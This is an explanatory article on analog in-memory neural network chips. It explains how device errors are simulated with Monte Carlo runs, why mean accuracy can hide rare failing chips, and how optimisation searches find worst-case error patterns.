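# Why average accuracy over random device errors can hide rare failures of neural networks on analog chips

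## How analog chips hold a network's weights and how their accuracy is estimated

An analog in-memory chip stores a neural network's weights, the numbers the network learns in training, as electrical conductances and multiplies by passing currents through them. Many papers call it a compute-in-memory (CiM) accelerator. Running a trained network consists mostly of multiplying lists of input values by large tables of weights. A conventional processor fetches the weights from a separate memory, which can take more time and energy than the arithmetic. An analog in-memory chip avoids this by doing the arithmetic where the weights are stored. In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, Karfakis and Gupta (2026) cite projections of 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's A100, a digital AI processor, for networks that fit on the chip.

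The drawback is that memory devices rarely settle at exactly the conductance engineers want, so every chip runs a slightly different network from the one its designers trained. Yan, Hu and Shi (2022) point out in *On the Reliability of Computing-in-Memory Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks* that developers cannot know a network's exact accuracy until they have put it on a particular copy of the chip. Before that, they can only estimate it, usually by simulating many imperfect chips and averaging the results.

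### The crossbar array

The working part of the chip is the crossbar array, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory device at every crossing. In resistive memory (RRAM or ReRAM), voltage pulses grow or break a thin conducting filament inside an insulator. In phase-change memory (PCM), heat from a current pulse makes a small volume of material glassy or crystalline. Both kinds of device keep their conductance when the power is off and can take values between fully on and fully off.

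A multiplication starts at the edge of the array, where digital-to-analog converters turn each input number into a voltage on one row. By Ohm's law, the device at a crossing passes a current equal to the row's voltage V times its own conductance g. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that flow into a column add up, so the column carries

I = V₁g₁ + V₂g₂ + … + Vₙgₙ

Each column's current represents a sum of products that the network layer needs, and all columns produce their sums at once. Analog-to-digital converters then turn the currents back into numbers. Layers too large for one array are split across several. Digital circuits add the partial sums and carry out the remaining steps of the network.

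Converters are large and use a lot of power, so designers give them few bits, which causes rounding and clipping. These errors follow from the design, so a designer can calculate them in advance, but the errors of the memory devices differ from chip to chip.

Conductance cannot be negative, so a signed weight is usually stored in a pair of devices and is proportional to the difference between their conductances. In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, IBM researchers put a speech network of 45 million weights on more than 140 million phase-change devices, each with its own error.

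### Errors that stay and errors that change

Device variation is the difference between a device's intended and actual conductance. An error pattern is one complete set of weight errors across all the devices on a chip.

Part of the error arises during manufacture and programming. Fabrication leaves devices slightly different from one another, so the same pulse sets two of them to different conductances. Programming adds random error, because a filament or a crystal never grows quite the same way twice. This part of the error stays fixed once programming stops. Yousuf and Lueker-Boden (2026) stress in *RACE-AIMC* that errors on real chips are not redrawn for each input, so their simulated chips keep the same error pattern across many inputs.

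Other errors change while the chip is in use. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (Syed, Coccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two in phase-change devices. Drift is a gradual fall in conductance after programming, and read noise is a random fluctuation around the resting value that differs at every reading.

Papers name these errors inconsistently. The *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) separates device-to-device, cycle-to-cycle and read-to-read variability, where a cycle is a round of programming. In *Accelerating Hybrid XOR-CNF Boolean Satisfiability Problems Natively with In-Memory Computing* (2025), cycle-to-cycle variation means thermal and electronic noise during operation. The same term can therefore mean a lasting error in one paper and a temporary one in another. It is safer to go by how a simulation treats each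 error. In the second paper, the simulation draws device-to-device errors once, at the start of a run, and draws new noise at every cycle.

*An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on five physical copies of a small chip that sorts 8-by-8-pixel images of arrows into four directions. Each copy classified all 4,078 test images ten times. Accuracy varied far more between chips than between repeats on the same chip. The standard deviation between repeats was below 0.14% on every chip, while the average shortfall against the software version ranged from 0.84% on the best chip to 2.18% on the worst. The chip holds its weights as capacitances, so the figures are only an analogy for chips that use conductances, and five copies are far too few to reveal a rare failure.

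### From device errors to weight errors

A single device can reliably hold only about 1 to 4 bits, so designers often split a weight over several devices, a practice known as bit slicing. For example, two 2-bit devices, each with levels from 0 to 3, can hold a 4-bit weight with a magnitude from 0 to 15. One device holds the upper two bits and the other holds the lower two. The chip multiplies the upper device's contribution by 4 and adds the lower device's, so an upper level of 2 and a lower level of 3 represent 2 × 4 + 3 = 11.

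The errors follow the same route. Yan, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Realistic Worst-Case Performance of NVCiM DNN Accelerators*, model each device as its target level plus a random error, and the weight error as the weighted sum of the device errors. With two 2-bit devices, and with the largest weight set to 1, this gives

weight error = (lower device's error + 4 × upper device's error) / 15

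If the device errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.1 level, their variances add. A factor of 4 in the error becomes a factor of 16 in the variance, so the standard deviation of the sum is 0.1 × √(1 + 16), or about 0.41 of a weight step. This is about 2.7% of the largest weight, which is 15 steps. The calculation leaves out the partner device of a signed pair, which would add more error.

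The upper device accounts for 16/17 of the variance, so splitting the weight gives little protection. If one device stored the whole weight with the same error of 0.1 level in a span of 3, the weight error would be 3.3%. Consistent with this, Xiao, Feinberg and colleagues (2021) found in *On the accuracy of analog neural network inference accelerators* that storing a whole weight as one analog quantity can be nearly as resilient to imprecise devices as spreading its bits over several.

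The model assumes that errors follow a Gaussian bell curve and that each device errs independently of its neighbors. Real errors can be correlated across a chip or have longer tails. Under the simple model, an error pattern is a long list of independent random numbers, which a computer can generate with little computation.

### Write-verify and the error bound

Engineers can shrink the programming error with write-verify, in which the chip programs a device, reads it back and corrects it until its error is within a set tolerance. *HARP* (Choi, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical loop for resistive memory. If the reading is more than half a level from the target, the circuit applies a pulse that raises or lowers the conductance toward it. Otherwise the circuit leaves the device alone, and after several acceptable readings in a row it freezes the device. Fine corrections each move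 the conductance by about a quarter of a level.

Repeatedly checking and adjusting a device's conductance is considerably more accurate than writing it without a check. In *Data-In-situ Computing with One-Pixel-Multiple-Memristor Architecture for Neuromorphic Sequential Vision*, Sun, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote image data into resistive devices with one pulse each and no check. Apart from some outliers, the conductances were within 20 microsiemens of their targets, on a scale of up to 320 microsiemens. Syed and colleagues used an iterative scheme to program eighteen target values ten times each to within 2%. Iterative programming is slow, but a chip that only runs a finished network needs programming once, so designers can usually accept the delay. Some verify only the devices that matter most.

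The device tolerance sets the error bound, which is the largest error that write-verify leaves on any one weight. In the example above, a tolerance of 0.1 level lets the two device errors add up to 0.1 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.5 of a weight step, or 3.3% of the largest weight. *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2022) uses an error bound of 0.03. The paper gives two different device tolerances, 0.1 and 0.06. On the scale used here, 0.1 gives a bound of about 3.3% and 0.06 gives 2%, so 0.1 fits the paper's bound better.

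A bound of this kind can fail on a real chip. The circuit checks each device with a noisy reading, so it can accept a device that is outside the tolerance. When Choi and colleagues simulated severe read noise, networks programmed by conventional write-verify lost more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A device can also drift past the limit after programming.

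Papers use both error bounds and Gaussian error models to describe devices after write-verify, but the two are different. A bound sets the largest possible error without giving probabilities for the errors within it. Analysts can use it to find the worst pattern of errors it allows. A Gaussian model gives the probability of errors of any size, so analysts can use it to estimate how often bad patterns occur. It has no largest possible error, and with a standard deviation of 0.1 level, about a third of devices have errors above 0.1 level in magnitude.

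### The Monte Carlo procedure

With a model of the errors in hand, designers estimate accuracy by repeated random simulation:

1. They measure real devices and fit a statistical model to the errors.
2. They take a trained network and work out the target conductance of every device.
3. They draw a random error for each device and add it to the target. The draws together make up one error pattern, which stands for one imaginary chip.
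4. They run the network with these altered weights on a set of test inputs and record the share of correct answers.
5. They discard the errors, draw a new pattern and repeat, ideally until the spread of recorded accuracies stops changing.

Steps 3 and 4 form one Monte Carlo run. The number of runs varies widely between studies. Yan, Hu and Shi report that earlier studies used up to 10,000, while Yan, Qin and colleagues say around 300 is usual. The example in *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit* (2023), a tutorial for a widely used simulator, uses five simulated instances at each of several times between a minute and a year after programming. Karfakis and Gupta give the mean and standard deviation over three runs for some networks and ten for others.

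The procedure averages twice. The first average is over test inputs, with the error pattern held fixed, and gives the accuracy of one chip. For example, a chip that classifies 9,800 of 10,000 test images correctly has an accuracy of 98%. The second average is over error patterns and gives the mean accuracy of the chips a factory might produce.

Both averages are percentages, so they are easy to confuse. A thousand chips have a mean accuracy of 98% if every chip scores 98%, but also if 980 chips score 100% and the other twenty score 0%. In the second case, a few users have a chip that is always wrong, and running it again doesn't help because the programming errors stay in place. A car or medical device carries only one or a few chips, so the accuracy of chips in other devices doesn't protect its passengers or patients.

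### The distribution of accuracy across chips

A histogram of the recorded accuracies keeps the information that the second average loses. The horizontal axis shows accuracy, and the height of each bar shows how many simulated chips reached it. When errors are small, most chips score just below the error-free network. The distribution cannot extend far to the right, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but it can have a long tail to the left. A tail failure is a rare error pattern in that tail that lowers accuracy below a stated minimum while mean accuracy stays high.

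The mean accuracy is close to that of most chips and changes little when a few fail. The k-th percentile accuracy, which the papers abbreviate as KPP, is the accuracy that all but the worst k% of error patterns reach. To find it, an analyst sorts the runs from lowest to highest accuracy. With 10,000 runs, the 1st percentile is about the hundredth-lowest value. The sorted results also give the failure probability, which is the chance that a randomly drawn error pattern brings accuracy below the acceptable minimum.

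Yan, Qin and colleagues computed 1st percentile accuracies for 4-bit weights, each stored on two 2-bit devices as in the worked example. They used LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. After ordinary training, its accuracy without device errors was 99.01%.

| Standard deviation of device error (levels) | 1st percentile accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.01% |
| 0.05 | 93.31% |
| 0.10 | 70.72% |
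| 0.15 | 38.15% |

At 0.10 level, where the typical weight error is the 2.7% calculated earlier, one simulated chip in a hundred scored below about 71%.

The minimum accuracy, at the far left of the curve, can mean two things. One is the lowest accuracy in a set of Monte Carlo runs, which depends on the number of runs. Ten runs, for example, have a 90% chance of including none of the worst 1% of patterns. The other is worst-case accuracy, the lowest accuracy that any error pattern within the error bound can cause, even if no random draw would ever produce that pattern. Yan, Hu and Shi used optimization to search for patterns that cause low accuracy and found some that reduced it to nearly zero, far below the lowest accuracy in 100,000 random runs.

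Mean accuracy is probably enough for a photo album or a voice-controlled lamp. The same research group is concerned with medical devices, flight control and nuclear systems, and its paper *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that average accuracy alone cannot establish that a chip is robust. Researchers who accept this still disagree about which measure should decide whether a chip can be used where its errors could kill. A percentile leaves some chips below it, and a worst case may never occur.

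## The case for mean accuracy over random draws

Most designers judge an analog in-memory chip by its mean accuracy, with good reason. No single device matters much in a network with millions of weights, and independent errors tend to offset one another when the chip adds up its currents. A few hundred Monte Carlo runs usually give a stable mean, however large the network is. But the mean can be stable even when some chips fail, if the failures are too rare to appear in the runs.

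### How errors cancel in a sum

Each column of the crossbar adds up many products of inputs and weights, often hundreds, and only the sum goes on to the next layer. Xiao and Feinberg therefore argue that the summed error in a column matters more for accuracy than the precision of individual weights.

If device i has a weight error eᵢ and receives the input xᵢ, the error in the column's sum is

e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + … + eₙxₙ

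Suppose the errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of σ. Positive and negative errors then partly cancel. If every input is 1, the variances of the errors in a column of n devices add up to nσ², so the standard deviation of the sum is σ√n. In a column of 400 devices with σ = 0.03, the typical error is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6. If all 400 devices were off by 0.03 in the same direction, the sum would be off by 12, twenty times as much. The chance that 400 independent errors even share the same sign is about 1 in 10¹²⁰.

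Whether 0.6 is a small error depends on the size of the correct sum. If most of the products have the same sign, the correct sum grows in proportion to n, and the relative error shrinks as the column gets longer. If the products largely cancel, the correct sum grows only as √n, as the error does, so the relative error doesn't shrink and may not be negligible even though the individual errors partly cancel.

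A similar cancellation occurs in the network's loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. Shi and Hashimoto (2024), in *Toward Robust Neural Network Computation on Emerging Crossbar-based Hardware and Digital Systems*, a conference tutorial, approximate the average change in loss as

average change in loss ≈ (σ²/2) × (H₁₁ + H₂₂ + … + Hₙₙ)

Here Hᵢᵢ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weight i, or how sharply the loss curves upward as that weight moves away from its trained value. The full expression also has a term proportional to eᵢeⱼ for every pair of weights. For independent errors with zero mean, these pair terms average to zero, which is why the formula is simple, but they don't vanish on any particular chip. The average therefore leaves out the extra damage that errors can do in combination.

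### Gaussian shifts at the output

In *Uncertainty Modeling of Emerging Device based Computing-in-Memory Neural Accelerators*, Yan, Juan and colleagues (2021) examined how such errors affect a network's final output. They trained LeNet to classify handwritten digits, then ran it on one randomly chosen test image with 10,000 different error patterns. LeNet outputs a score for each of the ten digits, and the digit with the highest score is its answer. For each digit, the researchers subtracted the error-free score from the 10,000 scores with errors and plotted the differences as a histogram. All ten histograms followed a Gaussian curve.

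They tested seven networks, from two-layer networks to the very deep ResNet-110, and trained each from three different starting points. The Gaussian curves fitted deep networks about as well as shallow ones. The first layer's outputs are Gaussian because each is a sum of Gaussian errors multiplied by fixed inputs. Later layers receive distorted versions of these values, but they add up so many that the totals are again close to Gaussian. The researchers left a formal proof to future work. They also simulated only weight errors that were independent and Gaussian.

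When outputs are Gaussian, the risk for a single image is easy to estimate. Suppose the correct digit's mean lead over a rival is three times the lead's standard deviation. The lead is then negative for about 0.13% of error patterns, so roughly one chip in 740 would misclassify the image.

A chip's accuracy depends on how it handles many images with the same error pattern, but the experiment held the image fixed and varied the errors. The scores for each image could be Gaussian whether every chip misreads a few images or a few chips misread all of them. The fit is also weak evidence about the far tail, because an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would occur only about once in 10,000 draws.

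### Fault tolerance in wide networks

A theory of random hardware faults supports the same intuition. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, study neurons that fail at random and then output zero. They assume that neurons fail independently, with a probability of at most about 1 in 1,000, and that each layer has at least about a hundred neurons. They also assume that as layers get wider, neighboring neurons compute similar things and the network's function stays smooth. Under these conditions, the variance of the output error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of neurons in a layer.

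They illustrate the best and worst cases with two toy networks. The numbers here are illustrative. Take 1,000 neurons that each output 1 and fail with probability p = 0.001. One network averages all of them. On average one neuron fails, which lowers the output by 0.001, and the standard deviation is √(p/n), also about 0.001. The other network copies one neuron's output and ignores the other 999. Its output is also 0.001 too low on average, but the standard deviation is about 0.032 because the output is either 1 or 0. The two networks have the same mean error, but only the second has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing completely.

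El-Mhamdi and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality to turn the variance into a guarantee. Under this inequality, the probability that a random quantity lands at least t from its mean is at most its variance divided by t². For the averaging network, the chance that the output drops at least 0.01 more than average is therefore at most 0.000001 / 0.0001, or 1%. This bound is very cautious, because such a drop requires at least eleven failed neurons, which has a probability of about 1 in 100 million.

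In experiments on handwritten digits, El-Mhamdi and colleagues found that the variance fell as 1/n, as predicted. They also tested three larger image networks on a single image, and those with wider layers tolerated failures better. They consider worst-case bounds too pessimistic for hardware, where faults are random. That is a serious argument for simulating random errors, but not quite for relying on the mean. They call a network fault-tolerant only if its loss is unlikely to rise above a set limit, and they use the mean and variance only to bound the probability that it does.

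The theory also fits analog chips only loosely. It describes a few neurons that fail completely, but on an analog chip nearly every weight is slightly wrong. The approximation behind it breaks down for ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero and so has a sharp corner.

Trejo Pizzo (2025), in *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks*, makes a related argument about devices stuck at one conductance. A signed weight is the difference between the conductances of two devices, and if one sticks, a controller can often adjust the other to restore that difference. The weight is lost only if both stick, so a fault rate of 1% per device becomes 0.01% per weight. Trejo Pizzo expects training on the chip itself to compensate for the loss of up to about 0.1% of weights. The paper doesn't support this calculation with Monte Carlo runs, and the calculation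 assumes that the two devices fail independently.

### How quickly the mean settles

The uncertainty of a mean from N independent runs is its standard error:

standard error = s / √N

where s is the standard deviation of accuracy between simulated chips. If s is 2 percentage points, 300 runs give a standard error of about 0.12 points. The estimate then has roughly a 95% chance of being within 0.23 points of the true mean. Ten runs would give a standard error of 0.63 points, and 10,000 runs would give 0.02.

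The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so a network with a billion weights needs no more runs than one with a thousand if accuracy varies as much from chip to chip in both. This is a great advantage, because nobody could try every combination of a billion errors. Even in the most extreme case, where half the chips score 100% and half score 0%, s is 50 points and 300 runs give a standard error of 2.9 points.

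Small samples can be enough when chips differ little. Karfakis and Gupta simulated ResNet-50, an image classifier, on phase-change memory. Without correction, its accuracy averaged 61.3% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. The spread is hard to estimate from three runs, so a standard 95% confidence interval extends about 7.7 points either way. With the researchers' method for reducing analog errors, accuracy averaged 73.7% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, which narrows the interval to about 0.25 points either way. Three runs are therefore enough to show that the method raises typical accuracy considerably.

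### What recent studies report

Qin and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that earlier studies mostly report average accuracy. Two years earlier, Shi and Hashimoto complained that evaluations used very few runs, such as ten. The practice of reporting averages dates back to at least 2022, when *CorrectNet* presented means and standard deviations of accuracy under independent weight errors.

*Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025), a study led by IBM researchers, follows the same pattern for language models. The researchers used an error model based on a 64-core phase-change chip and repeated each noisy test with ten random seeds, which they found crucial for meaningful comparisons. Phi-3-mini, a small language model from Microsoft, scored 79.91% without device errors on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With device errors, it averaged 58.48%, with a spread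 of 8.10 points. Training with injected errors reduced the spread to 0.97 points.

If the spread is a standard deviation, very different sets of chips could have the same mean and spread. In one set of ten, five chips might score about 66% and five about 51%. In another, nine might score about 61% and the tenth about 35%. A buyer would care about the difference but couldn't see it from the mean and standard deviation.

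Büchel and colleagues also measured how often the models refused harmful requests. Phi-3-mini refused 82% of them without device errors. With errors and no special training, it refused 73.3% on average, with a spread of 6.71 points. Chips holding the same model can therefore differ in safety as well as accuracy.

Circuit studies often use even fewer draws. Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, simulated a network of 1,247 transistors that reads handwritten digits and stores its learned values as gate voltages. They tested ten levels of mismatch between transistors, from 0.2 to 50 times a reference level based on a commercial transistor's specifications. At each level they drew five error patterns and reported the mean and standard deviation. Accuracy hardly changed as mismatch increased more than tenfold. This is good evidence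 about typical circuits, but if one circuit in a hundred failed at some level, five draws would include no failures about 95% of the time.

The circuit test in *State-Dependent Memristor Dynamics for Device-Informed Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity in Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) used a single set of device errors for all 150 images, and the array classified 145 of the images correctly. Because the test covered only one simulated chip, it doesn't show how much accuracy would vary between chips.

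One reason for the small number of draws is the amount of computation that simulations require. *Compact and Energy-Efficient Memristive Spiking Neuromorphic Accelerator for Bio-inspired Interception Tasks* (2026) reports that repeatedly simulating its whole system at the transistor level would take too much computation. The study instead simulated variations of a single neuron circuit, then gave each neuron in the system a random sample from the results. This made it possible to evaluate 200 versions of the complete system.

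Papers with larger run counts may be measuring something else. *STRIDe* (2026), a paper on a magnetic memory design, reports 1,000 Monte Carlo simulations for each possible output value of an array. These show whether the currents for neighboring values overlap, which could make the circuit misread one value as another, but not how often a complete network would fail.

### A rare failure that barely changes the mean

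Suppose that 9,999 chips in 10,000 have an accuracy of about 95%, and that one in 10,000 has an error pattern that lowers accuracy to 10%. On a task with ten classes, 10% is no better than guessing. The mean is

0.9999 × 95% + 0.0001 × 10% = 94.9915%

The failures lower mean accuracy by only 0.0085 percentage points. If a manufacturer put one chip in each of a million cars, about a hundred cars would have a chip that performs no better than chance, but the mean would still round to 95.0%.

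The chance that N runs miss the failure entirely is 0.9999ᴺ:

| Monte Carlo runs | Chance of missing the failure |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% |
| 300 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 37% |

Reporting the standard deviation as well doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the ordinary chips have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Rare failures raise the true standard deviation to almost 1 point, because the calculation squares each 85-point drop. But a sample that contains no failures will have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. With 300 runs, the analyst would calculate a standard error of about 0.03 points and report a precise mean without knowing that the sample had missed the failures.

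Waiting until the mean stops changing does not help either. The mean settles once the analyst has seen enough ordinary chips, while an estimate of the failure rate depends on how many failures have turned up. At 300 runs, the expected number of failures is 0.03. Even if a failure appears at run 10,000, it moves the running mean by less than 0.01 points, so a graph of the mean would look flat before and after. Bounding the rate of a rare event usually takes far more runs than estimating the mean, and the number of runs must be calculated separately.

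Fitting a Gaussian curve to the observed accuracies and extending it into the tail can underestimate the probability of rare failures. In the example, an accuracy of 10% is 170 standard deviations below the mean of the ordinary chips, so the curve would put its probability at practically zero. This extrapolation assumes that whatever causes small differences between ordinary chips also causes the failures. That assumption is wrong if certain combinations of errors do disproportionate damage, and the ordinary chips provide no evidence about whether any do.

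The rate of one in 10,000 is hypothetical, and the damaging patterns that researchers have found by searching may be far rarer.

### Where the mean is the right number

Mean accuracy is the right measure when every mistake does about the same harm, regardless of which chip makes it. The expected harm is then the number of answers times the average error rate times the harm per mistake, however the mistakes are distributed among chips. An online service that sorts holiday photos on thousands of chips comes close to meeting this condition, particularly if it sends each user's requests to many of them. A bad chip would then missort a few photos for each of many users, who could easily correct them.

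In medical screening, the system with the higher average accuracy may not be the better choice. Shi and Hashimoto describe a system that finds all the cancer cells 99% of the time and none the other 1%. They would prefer one that always finds at least some of the cells, though its average could easily be lower, because a doctor who sees a few can look for more.

The mean is also more informative about temporary errors than about permanent ones. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that an average over random faults can describe either many devices with permanent faults or repeated use of one device whose faults come and go. If errors change at every reading, a user gets close to the average accuracy over time, but lasting programming errors do not average out this way.

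Designers also need a quick way to compare designs, and the mean works well for this. Yan, Juan and colleagues built an automatic search for networks that tolerate device errors and used it to score 2,000 candidates on CIFAR-10. When the search scored each candidate by its mean accuracy over five error patterns, the chosen network averaged 75.94% accuracy in a final test of 10,000 runs. With 100 patterns per candidate, the chosen network averaged 79.84%, but the search took 255 hours instead of 118.

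They also tried scoring candidates by what they call the 95% minimum, apparently the accuracy that 95% of error patterns reach. The network chosen this way had a 95% minimum of 77.98%, compared with 77.82% for the one chosen by its mean over 100 patterns, but its mean accuracy was 1.45 points lower. Choosing by the mean therefore lowered the 95% minimum by only 0.16 points in this experiment. However, the 95% minimum doesn't show how far accuracy falls in the worst 5% of error patterns, which is where a failure as rare as one in 10,000 would be.

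## The case for searching for the worst error pattern

Random draws easily miss a rare failure, so in 2022 Yan and colleagues proposed using optimization to find the error pattern that does the most damage within the error bound. They argued that designers of safety-critical systems must consider worst-case performance "regardless of its likelihood". Yan, Hu and Shi added a faster search in *Compute-in-Memory based Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems* (2023).

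Searching for the worst error pattern also requires less knowledge of the devices. To calculate a failure probability, an analyst must know the distribution of the errors and whether devices err independently. Worst-case accuracy depends only on the error bound, so it holds even if neighboring devices tend to err in the same direction.

### The problem to solve

Let W stand for the trained weights, ΔW for the error pattern and ε for the error bound. The task is to

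minimize the number of test images that the network with weights W + ΔW classifies correctly, subject to |ΔWᵢ| ≤ ε for every weight i

Worst-case accuracy is the lowest share of test images that the network classifies correctly under any single error pattern. The same pattern must apply to every image because programming errors stay fixed from one image to the next.

Trying every error pattern to find the worst one is impossible in practice. ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, has about 11 million weights. Even if each error could only be +ε or −ε, the number of possible patterns would have more than three million digits. Gradient descent, the method that trains networks, doesn't work directly either, because it follows the slope of a quantity downhill and the number of correct answers has no useful slope. That number stays constant while a weight changes slightly, then jumps when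 the network's answer for an image changes from right to wrong.

### Lowering margins instead of counting mistakes

Yan and colleagues therefore replace the count with a quantity that changes gradually. This quantity is the margin, calculated separately for each image:

margin = score of the true class − highest score of any other class

It is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. The search minimizes the sum, over all test images, of

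p = max(margin, 0)

Suppose the true class scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong class scores 3, so p = 2. If errors change these scores to 3 and 4, the margin is −1, p = 0, and the network misclassifies the image. Because p has no slope for misclassified images, the search concentrates on images the network still classifies correctly.

The published formulas are inconsistent about the sign of the margin. In 2022, Yan and colleagues printed the rival's score minus the true class's score. In 2023, they put the true class first in a list of candidate formulas but reversed the order in the equation for the one they chose. With the reversed order, p rises from 0 to 1 in the example, so minimizing it would prevent the mistake. It would also stay at zero for every image the network gets right, so the search would have no gradient to follow. Weng, Zhao and colleagues, in *Towards Certificated Model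 Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, minimize a margin over the same kind of weight error and put the true class first. Accuracy fell to nearly zero in Yan and colleagues' experiments, so the reversed sign is probably a misprint.

Lowering the sum of margins does not always lower the number of correct answers. Reducing one image's margin from 10 to 6 lowers the sum by 4 but changes no answers, while two images with margins of 1 could both turn wrong for a reduction of only 2. Minimizing the sum and minimizing the number of correct answers are sure to have the same solution only if some error pattern within the bound makes every image wrong.

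### Enforcing the error bound

Gradient descent on the margins alone would let the errors grow without limit. To prevent this, Yan and colleagues add a Lagrange term, which builds the constraint into the quantity that the search minimizes:

c × (sum of p over all images) + (largest |ΔWᵢ| − ε)

The first part favors wrong answers, the second part penalizes large weight errors, and the constant c sets the balance between them. For any given c, subtracting ε has no effect on which pattern is best, because ε is a fixed number. The search therefore has to find a c that keeps the errors within the bound:

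1. Choose a value of c.
2. Run gradient descent on the error pattern, leaving the trained weights unchanged.
3. Compare the largest weight error with ε. If it is within the bound, try a larger c, and if it is not, try a smaller one. Halve the range of candidates each time.
4. Keep the largest c that satisfies the bound, and measure accuracy with the error pattern it produced.

This binary search works only if the largest error grows steadily with c. Yan and colleagues observed this in experiments but did not prove it. They say the search takes about as much time and memory as training the network. The final values of c ranged from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻³, so a value that works for one network is a poor guide for another. For LeNet, the small digit classifier, their graph covers values from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁷, but their list of settings gives 10⁻³, and they don't explain the difference.

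### A faster search that uses only signs

The 2023 version avoids the constant c altogether. It starts with no errors and calculates, for each weight, whether increasing it would raise or lower the margins. It then moves every weight by the same small step η in the direction that lowers them:

new error = old error − η × sign(slope of p)

The search takes ε/η steps, where η is the step size, so no weight can move by more than ε. With a bound of 0.03 and a step of 0.001, for example, it takes 30 steps. A larger step makes the search faster but less precise.

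The printed algorithm does not enforce this limit. It makes ε/η passes through the data but takes a step for every batch of images, and it never cuts the errors back to the bound. With 100 batches per pass, a weight could move by 3.0 instead of 0.03. Yan and colleagues write that the errors stay strictly within the bound, so their actual program presumably stops the errors at the bound or trims them back to it.

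Yan and colleagues tested the faster search on four networks with a bound of 0.03, and it took about half as long as the original. It was slightly less effective on LeNet, where it lowered accuracy to 11.31% instead of 7.35%, and on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, where it reached 2.03% instead of 0.00%. On ConvNet, a smaller CIFAR-10 classifier, it lowered accuracy to 1.51%, while the original search reached only 4.27%, so the original had not found the worst pattern. Yan and colleagues suggest that they had not tuned the original search's settings well enough.

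The faster search closely resembles an earlier attack by Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*. That attack repeatedly applies

new weights = clip(current weights + α × sign(slope of the loss))

where α is the step size and the clip operation brings back any weight that has moved more than ε from its trained value. The attack raises the ordinary classification loss instead of lowering the margins. Tsai and colleagues were partly concerned with security, where an attacker might deliberately alter the weights in a chip's memory.

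### The comparison on six networks

In 2022, Yan and colleagues compared their original search with a slightly modified version of this attack and with 100,000 random draws. They used 4-bit weights for LeNet and ConvNet, 8-bit weights for the larger networks, and an error bound of 0.03 throughout. Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet are sets of photographs in 200 and 1,000 classes, respectively.

| Network and data | Accuracy without errors | Lowest in 100,000 random draws | Earlier weight attack | Search | Minutes: draws / attack / search |
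|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 99.12% | 97.34% | 13.44% | 7.35% | 900 / 3.3 / 5.5 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.31% | 60.12% | 10.00% | 4.27% | 2,700 / 4.2 / 6.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.14% | 88.77% | 10.00% | 0.00% | 5,400 / 13.3 / 20.0 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.23% | 25.33% | 0.50% | 0.00% | 14,400 / 40.0 / 60.0 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.75% | 43.98% | 0.10% | 0.00% | 231,000 / 1,980 / 2,880 |
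| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59% | 66.43% | 0.10% | 0.06% | 313,800 / 2,530 / 3,820 |

The contrast is clearest for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where none of the 100,000 random chips scored below 88.77%, but the search found an error pattern within the same bound that made every answer wrong. The search was also much faster, taking two days of computation for ResNet-18 on ImageNet compared with about 160 days for the random draws.

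The earlier attack had already produced useless networks, and for a safety engineer there is little difference between 10% and 0% accuracy. On the five photograph tasks, the attack lowered accuracy to exactly the level of random guessing, which is also what a network scores if it gives every image the same answer. To go lower, a search also has to make the network misclassify images of the class it now favors. The attack may stop short of this because the loss can keep rising as the network becomes more confident in its wrong answers, whereas the margin formula does not reward that added confidence. This would also explain why the sign-gradient search, which takes almost the same steps as the attack, got ConvNet down to 1.51%.

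Yan and colleagues conclude from the table that deeper networks are more vulnerable, because errors accumulate from layer to layer. The evidence for this is thin, because ResNet-18 and ConvNet also differ in size and weight precision, and their ranking reverses under random draws. In the worst draw, ConvNet lost 25 points on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 lost only 6. A designer relying on random draws would therefore choose ResNet-18, even though ConvNet did better under the search.

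### How the failing LeNet behaves

Yan and colleagues found that the LeNet that the search had reduced to 7.35% accuracy classified nearly all images of 0, 2, 3 and 6 as 1, along with most images of the other digits. It classified about 40% of the images of 1 correctly, 50% as 2 and 10% as 3.

The LeNet on this chip was also more confident when it was wrong. The probability it assigned to its own answer averaged 0.90 for wrong answers and 0.47 for right ones, whereas the error-free LeNet had a confidence close to 1 on all images. The common safeguard of ignoring low-confidence answers would therefore discard mainly correct answers on this chip and keep mainly wrong ones. Counting how often each digit is given as an answer would be more useful, because a digit reader that almost always answers 1 is easy to notice.

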